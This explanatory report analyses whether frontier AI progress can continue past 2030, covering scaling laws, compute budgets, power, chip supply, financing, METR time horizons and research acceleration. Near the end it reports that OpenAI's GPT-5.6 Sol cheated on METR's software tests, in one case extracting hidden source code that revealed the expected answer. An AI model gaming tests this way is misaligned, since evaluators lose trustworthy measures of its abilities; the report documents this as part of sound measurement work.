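# Can frontier AI progress continue after 2030 on synthetic data, multimodal training and automated web collection?

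## What drives frontier AI progress, and why is 2030 the date in question?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. They are large neural networks that learn from text and, increasingly, from images, audio and video. Developers have improved them largely by training each generation with more computation and more data. Several forecasters expect both to grow more slowly from about 2030, as spending, chips, electricity and the supply of human-written text approach their limits. If text runs short, developers can have models write new training data, train on images, audio and video, or use automated programs to collect more data from the web. How far these options could sustain progress depends on what has driven it so far.

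### How a model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

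Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Developers rarely publish it, but in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave figures for a sample of the company's own code that is kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models have fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability on the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. That seemingly modest improvement separates GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, from the model at 0.76, which produced what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

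After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and a verifier (a program, a proof checker or another model) judges the results. Training then makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely. This stage led to reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Because the model learns from its own attempts at a set of problems, this stage needs a great deal of computation but comparatively little human text. Pretraining loss does not reflect the resulting improvement, as OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises capability without changing the loss.

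### Why equal gains cost multiples

In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team built to test it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of data. The team estimated the constants A, B, a and b from its experiments and found that a was about 0.34 and b about 0.28.

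A second rule is that training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, is about 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token. Roughly two of the six are for making the model's prediction, and roughly four are for working out the correction.

Suppose for simplicity that a and b both equal one third. Halving either penalty then takes eight times as many parameters or tokens, because the cube root of eight is two. The sequence below starts from a small model.

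| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Training compute (6ND) | Loss above the floor E, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1 |
| 80 billion | 1.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/2 |
| 640 billion | 12.8 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1/4 |
| 5.1 trillion | 102 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1/8 |

Each halving of the avoidable loss requires eight times as much text and 64 times as much compute. The compute in the lower rows is on the scale of real projects. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a much-discussed forum post, that the data centre under construction for OpenAI in Abilene would be able to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026.

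All four rows use 20 tokens per parameter. In the Chinchilla experiments, roughly this ratio was compute-optimal, meaning it gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. The best ratio may be higher for newer models. Nesov cites a measurement of 40 tokens per parameter from the makers of Llama 3, Meta's open model. He also cites evidence that a sparse model, which uses only one in 32 of its parameters on each token, needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a conventional one.

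### A shortage of compute and a shortage of data

The formula also shows why these two shortages need different remedies.

If the 12.8 trillion tokens in the third row were all the text in existence, developers could still build larger models and A/N^a would keep shrinking, but the data penalty, B/D^b, would stay the same. In this example the two penalties are equal in every row, so the data penalty in the third row is one eighth on the table's scale. No amount of extra compute could reduce the avoidable loss below one eighth, the level that the model in the last row reaches with 64 times the compute and eight times the text.

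If text were unlimited but compute stopped growing at 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more text of the same quality would not lower the loss. Compute is about 6ND, so a developer could train on more tokens only by making the model smaller, and the third row already has the best split between model size and tokens.

Model-written data, multimodal training (text together with images, audio or video) and web collection therefore mainly address the data shortage. They help with a compute shortage only where a model learns more per operation from the new data than from the old. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI study commissioned by Google DeepMind, describes reinforcement learning as a way of using compute to generate data for reasoning training. That would relieve the data shortage but make compute scarcer.

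### Spending, hardware, data and methods

Training compute grows mostly through larger budgets and better price-performance, meaning that each dollar of hardware buys more computation. Nesov separates the two by comparing the systems that train frontier models. GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022, and he expected the Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. He estimates that raw computing speed increases about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55 times a year. Price-performance improved by only about 1.4 times a year, and the rest of the increase came from budgets, which more than doubled annually.

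If budgets stop growing, compute growth falls from 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times, and a tenfold increase takes almost seven years instead of less than two. Epoch AI gives a somewhat higher historical rate for training compute, four to five times a year since 2010. Part of the gap arises because Nesov counts the speed of the hardware, which leaves out the increase in the length of training runs.

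Datasets for general-purpose models recently grew by 2.7 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Under the Chinchilla rule alone, growth would be slower. Tokens in the table rise with the square root of compute, so compute growth of four to five times a year would require data to grow by a little over two times. Developers often train a model on more text than the rule recommends because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Sparse designs also increase the amount of training data needed, and both practices bring the data shortage closer.

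The remaining input is better methods, which are designs, training recipes and choices of data that get a lower loss or a more capable model from the same compute. They are the hardest input to forecast. Epoch AI argues that the most valuable methods are those that let developers use more compute, and it cites some evidence that researchers need growing compute to discover them. If so, slower compute growth would eventually slow the discovery of better methods too. Epoch AI calls this a key uncertainty, since capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck.

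### How fast the frontier is moving

We need a measure of current progress to judge whether progress after 2030 counts as sustained. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, adjusting for the difficulty of each. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another model's, as Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains.

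Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI estimate dated the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A year of progress at the current rate equals about 70% of the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

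Fourteen points a year is thus a reasonable yardstick for the 2030s, and a drop to six or eight would return the frontier to roughly its pace before reasoning models. The yardstick may already be a little low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that, on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). For all developers together the figure is 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A crude calculation from Epoch AI's scores gives a similar result: the best score rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and by about 17 a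 year from then to GPT-6 Astra. But a trend based on two endpoints is unreliable, and Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models.

METR warns that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. So the ECI climbed quickly through 2025 while pretraining improved slowly, at least at OpenAI and on this one sample of code. Later training stages probably account for much of the ECI's rise in that period. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent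 to AI systems that help with the research.

### Where 2030 comes from

The year 2030 entered the debate largely as the horizon of Epoch AI's forecasts, and nobody has measured a limit that falls in that year. In a 2024 feasibility study, Epoch AI examined whether electric power, chip production, data, and the delays that arise because some training steps must wait for others would allow training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year to the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030, with power as the first constraint to bind. It estimated that the available data would be enough for a run of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. At the low end of that range, there would be too little data for the run that power and chips allow. *AI in 2030* kept the same end date.

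Projected limits on budgets and text also happen to fall close to 2030. Nesov estimates that a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he does not consider plausible unless AI has become far more capable by then. He expects text to run out around 2029, and Epoch AI thinks it might run out by 2030. The dates for both limits are projected from current trends and could move by years.

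Even if compute growth slows on schedule, the effect on AI progress would take time to show. A commenter on Nesov's post points out that developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems, and that research on better methods would continue for a while on existing hardware. If compute growth slows greatly by 2029, the commenter expects progress to be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

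### Three expectations

Epoch AI sees no single compelling reason why current growth should stop before 2030. It projects that the largest models that year will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of its study. It says finding data may be difficult but "should be surmountable" with synthetic and multimodal data. The extrapolation ends in 2030, so it supports a strong starting point for the next decade but provides little evidence about progress after that.

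Nesov expects a long slowdown if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Growth would then slow to 1.4 times a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050, with no new natural text to accompany it. In 2025, when the public evidence covered little beyond competition mathematics and coding, he also suspected that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. The ECI has shown no stall since then.

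Another view is that AI systems will change the pace of research before either shortage takes hold. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, though people remain central to the work. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but METR has little confidence in that finding, which extends only to late 2027, well short of 2030.

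## Why might the growth of training compute slow around 2030?

Growth in training compute might slow mainly because budgets for it have more than doubled each year and cannot grow that fast for long. How long they can keep doing so depends on what AI companies earn, what investors will lend them, and how quickly suppliers can add chips, power and data centres.

### Nesov's calculation

*Slowdown After 2028* follows the largest training systems in two-year steps.

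| Year | Chips | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost of the system | Training run it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 (projected) | not given | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

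The costs, which include buildings and networking as well as chips, rise 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. Over the same two years, the price of 10¹⁵ operations per second falls from about $45,000 to about $22,000, so price-performance improves 1.42-fold a year. Nesov extends the rise in costs to project $140 billion for 2028 and $770 billion for 2030.

He expects the next 2,000-fold increase in training compute by about 2050, assuming that spending on a system stays at $140 billion until then. Compute would then grow only because hardware gets cheaper, and at 1.4-fold a year, a 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 or 23 years.

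Readers of the post questioned both the flat spending and the growth figure of 1.4 times a year. One commenter estimated growth from the supply of chips instead, by multiplying the growth in chip production, in computing speed per unit of chip area, and in the share of all chips that one training run uses. For the next few years, this gave growth of about 3.4 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. After the boom, the share would stop growing, but production might still grow 1.3 times a year and chip speed 1.2 times, for combined growth of about 1.55 times a year. The commenter suspected that Nesov's figure was lower partly because he kept chip designers' profit margins constant, although slower growth in demand should reduce them.

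Nesov argued that eliminating profit margins would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, which would save 2.8 years out of 22.5 and could happen only once. If it happened before 2030, the slowdown afterwards would look even sharper.

Nesov conceded that spending might keep growing. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI investment follows a similar path, spending on a training system might grow 1.1-fold a year. Combined with 1.4-fold annual gains in price-performance, that again gives compute growth of about 1.55-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. However, Nesov predicted a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

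Another commenter thought even 1.4 might be too high, because chip companies pay for research out of sales, and if sales stop growing, hardware might almost stop improving. Nesov replied that 1.4 was an extrapolation of a long trend, and agreed that the slowdown would be worse if the trend broke. Even at the optimistic 1.55, a tenfold increase in compute would take more than five years.

### Larger projects take longer

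Epoch AI gives a separate reason to expect slower growth, even if spending does not level off. Investors do not know how much a much larger system will earn, so they prefer to fund a smaller step, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. The time from planning a project to deploying the model also increases as projects grow.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
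|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. It started from an estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2 times a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would appear around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than a hundredfold increase, so one year per tenfold step would alone explain only about two years of the five-year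 delay. The rest comes from letting delays accumulate as the projects grow.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and Epoch AI acknowledges several reasons it might be smaller. Its central figure varies between eight months and a year per tenfold increase, and it considers four months plausible. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for a product. Companies can also build faster, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days rather than the typical one to two years. But Epoch AI also cites Meta's planned Hyperion site, which has a lead time of four to five years.

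The model also covers a company's total stock of compute, and training runs need not slow as soon as growth in that stock does. A developer could keep expanding its runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of its chips for training.

Investors have not yet become as cautious as the argument predicts. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of publications, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year in November 2026 and Anthropic's fourfold. The evidence from construction is more mixed. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year. But *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of the institute's posts, forecasts that no site will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre, until the second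 half of 2027. Long construction times could cause such a gap. Epoch AI expects capacity to return to trend soon afterwards, which would be evidence against a lasting slowdown.

### Power, chips and latency

Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study examined what was physically possible by 2030, leaving aside who would pay for it. Its estimates for three constraints follow.

| Constraint | Supply available to one training run by 2030 | Largest run it allows |
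|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | equivalent of 20–400 million H100 chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI estimated the power a 2030 training run would need by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A 2030 run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or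 around 6 gigawatts.

Latency limits how much training a company can complete in a few months, even with unlimited chips. Before a model can update its parameters, data must pass through all its layers in order and a correction must pass back. Larger models need more of these sequential steps. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain point this makes training less efficient. The lower estimate for this limit is 15 times the compute of the training run that Epoch AI considered feasible in 2030. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, developers would reach the limit about two years later, unless they found faster ways to connect chips or could process more tokens per step.

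Power has so far expanded faster than these estimates suggested. The 2024 study put AI data centres in North America at 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and projected roughly 30 gigawatts in the United States by 2030. By July 2026, AI computing was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, although the comparison is loose because the areas differ. Company plans are also ahead of the study. It projected that the best-supplied US company could devote about 8 gigawatts to a single training run by 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for all purposes at the end of 2025 and forecasts a total in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. However, sites with a working grid connection remain scarce, which is partly why Anthropic is using five sites from several developers.

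In 2024, Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks in chip manufacturing: advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory accounted for 63% of AI chip component costs in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. The increase could reflect higher prices or more memory in each chip.

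AI companies also have to divide their chips between training models and running them for customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4 times a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is highly uncertain because it relies on indirect measures, such as the number of tokens Google processes. But rental prices for AI chips did rise by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

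Newer chips may relieve some of that pressure. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Developers can therefore serve more customers with the same number of chips and keep more chips for training. The chips' capacity for training has not grown nearly as fast as their capacity to run agents.

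### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic can get more computing power even if the world's supply doesn't grow, because other users still hold most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 had the combined power of about 16 million H100s. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably more than 1 million, so together they had 15–20%. With xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still below half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and models for images, biology or robotics.

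OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's compute in May 2026, and their compute and the world's kept growing at these rates, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the chip industry.

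For training compute to keep growing fourfold a year, total capital spending on AI would have to more than double annually, even after allowing for cheaper chips. Epoch AI starts from about $1 trillion in 2027, which doubles each year to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of the world's current annual output. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, it describes compute growth slowing rather than suddenly stopping, because a constant annual budget still buys additional chips each year and the chips continue to improve.

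More recent figures from Epoch AI show that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If this continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, which is slower than in 2025. If the two companies' computing power still grew fourfold a year, their share would reach 80% around 2029 instead of 2031.

Chip sales may have slowed further within this period, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a pause between product generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. Meanwhile, shipments of Google's TPU chips are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's total and more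 than OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025.

### Can the companies borrow enough?

The largest developers plan to use far more compute than their profits can pay for. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed such a plan. The company announced a $50 billion investment in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has since identified almost $50 billion of related debt.

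The largest part is a $34.5 billion loan package for more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems. The lenders lend to a company created for the purpose, which buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying and selling the equipment does not cover what is owed on that part, Broadcom must make up the shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion.

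A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The operator Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic's use, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack cannot pay the rent.

Interest rates give some idea of what these guarantees are worth. The largest guaranteed portion of the TPU debt pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The rates differ partly because the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last.

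Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, which seems right for the next year or two. Lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, and Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to support more than 20 gigawatts in a similar way by 2028. But only 13% of the TPU debt has no guarantee and depends on Anthropic's own credit and equipment. If projects continue to grow, guarantors will have to accept much larger risks, or lenders will have to lend to AI companies without guarantees.

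The Information reports an opposing view that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection of demand for 156 gigawatts by 2030. On these figures, total investment could approach $7 trillion. Anthropic's $50 billion is less than 1% of that, so its success is weak evidence about whether the whole industry can borrow enough by 2030.

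### The funding assumptions in late 2026

Most of the spending comes from five companies known as hyperscalers: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put their combined capital expenditure at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts imply about $755 billion for 2026, and the paper's estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion. The 2026 figure equals 2.4% of US GDP, above the 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They also treat the spending as evidence that the companies expect such profits, though those expectations could be wrong.

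Budgets have kept rising so far, as Nesov expected. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Tripling that again would mean $150 billion in 2027. These figures cover compute for all purposes, much of it rented, so they aren't directly comparable with the $140 billion cost of building a single training system. But the rise in spending makes a system of that size in 2028 more plausible than it was when Nesov called it borderline.

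Nesov's cost estimates now look somewhat low. Epoch AI puts the initial cost of a typical 1-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, while Nesov estimated $22–28 billion for a site planned to reach about 1.2 gigawatts. He later used $200 billion for 5 gigawatts, or $40 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. His assumption about price-performance looks more accurate, since Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

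Revenue has done much better than the slowdown scenario assumed. In the discussion of his post, Nesov suggested that the winning companies' revenue might level off at around $100 billion a year each, like that of today's technology giants, if AI did not improve much. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Neither company had reached $100 billion on its own, but Anthropic was reportedly at $65 billion by the end of July.

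This growth cannot continue for long without transforming the economy. If AI revenue tripled every year, You and Bye calculate, it would equal the size of the world economy in about six years. They also see a possible slowdown during 2026, though the figures are too uncertain to confirm it. Even so, AI is much closer than it was in 2025 to the commercial success that would postpone a funding limit.

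Hyperscalers are losing the ability to pay for construction from their own income. Epoch AI finds that their capital expenditure has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while cash from their operations has grown only 23% a year. If these trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeds its cash flow, while Alphabet's would do so in early 2027 and Microsoft's only in late 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

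FactSet (2026) describes growing use of loans, new shares and leases to cover the difference, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares. All five companies remain profitable, so they can continue this spending for some time. But it now depends much more on investors' confidence, and a fall in confidence would also weaken companies such as Google that guarantee the AI developers' debts.

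Analysts expect spending to nearly level off by the end of the decade, though we do not yet know whether it will. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If spending levels off, new chip capacity would grow only as fast as price-performance. If sales of chip capacity grew 2.5 times a year until 2027 and 1.4 times a year after that, and no chips were retired, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 1.8 times in 2028, 1.6 times in 2029 and 1.55 times in 2030. Growth would approach Nesov's 1.4 times a year only gradually, and the leading developers could increase their compute faster for a while by taking a larger share of the total.

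These forecasts may well be too low. The analysts' estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, so their figure for 2030 deserves little confidence. A $770 billion training system in 2030 no longer looks impossible. Spread over two years, its cost would be about a third of the spending that analysts now forecast for all five hyperscalers. A single developer could spend that much only if AI revenue kept growing rapidly for several more years, or if lenders kept expecting it to.

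## If compute grows more slowly, how much does capability slow?

Capability need not slow as much as compute growth, unless the discovery of better methods slows too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that this discovery depends entirely on compute, and projects capability delays of several years.

### What the time horizon measures

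They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines task length as the time a human expert needs, however long the agent takes. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

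*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. At the same success rate, GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, GPT-5 reached 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours. Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%.

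Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that we can learn almost nothing about real work from the measure. Software scores the tasks, none of them involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased sample of its peers. These are good reasons not to equate a 12-hour horizon with the ability to do 12 hours of a programmer's job. The trend can still show how quickly models improve on tasks of this kind.

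### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability, C is training compute, and A is the quality of methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles. A × C is effective compute. The second equation gives the speed at which methods improve. E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas, and λ is the return on it. β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve.

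When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, methods eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. If training compute grows in step with experimental compute, effective compute then depends only on how fast compute grows. The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer that the ratio between the two rates is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold growth.

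They checked one step of the argument on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the methods are nearly the same and the compute differs, so the horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. Most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation (R-squared of 0.906) once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level.

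The line flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model short of data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, R-squared rose to 0.949. The corrected slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This result supports the first equation across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. The second equation remains untested. For years, compute grew while methods improved, so the historical record cannot show how quickly methods would have improved with fewer experiments.

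The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. On those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI agents would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen after compute slows.

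The delays could be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, because each further increase in the horizon would then take more compute than the last. In that version of the model, the delay for even one-week tasks at 50% reliability is seven years, compared with two in the main version.

### How the forecast has aged

The forecast assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months as long as compute grows at its old rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at only four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

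Faster growth brings the one-month milestone forward. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A working month is 167 hours, about three and a half doublings away. Models would reach it around the middle of 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in the second half of 2027 if it doubles every four. Either way, compute growth would have had little time to slow, so the delay until 2033 probably no longer applies to this milestone. A slowdown would delay harder milestones, such as month-long tasks at 80% reliability or tasks that take a person a year.

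Those dates are rough because METR's tests have become too easy for the best models. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain, ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated attempts to cheat. In one case, METR (2026) found that the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

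OpenAI's spending projections are also out of date, since they predate the 2026 surge in AI revenue. Higher spending before 2028 would bring every milestone forward. But the delays in the model come from slower growth after 2028, so the slowdown would remain unless budgets kept multiplying after that.

### How much depends on better methods

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly methods improve. The compute needed to match the pretraining loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A 2024 estimate for pretraining as a whole is threefold a year. Estimates that also count later training stages range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

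The 3.5-fold estimate comes from Whitfill and colleagues and is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) responds to training compute, with a result equivalent to about 15 points for every tenfold increase. They treat an improvement in methods as equivalent to increasing compute by the same factor. On that basis, compute growth of 3.55 times a year adds about 8 points annually, and a threefold annual improvement in methods adds about 7. The total of 15 is close to the current pace of 14 points a year.

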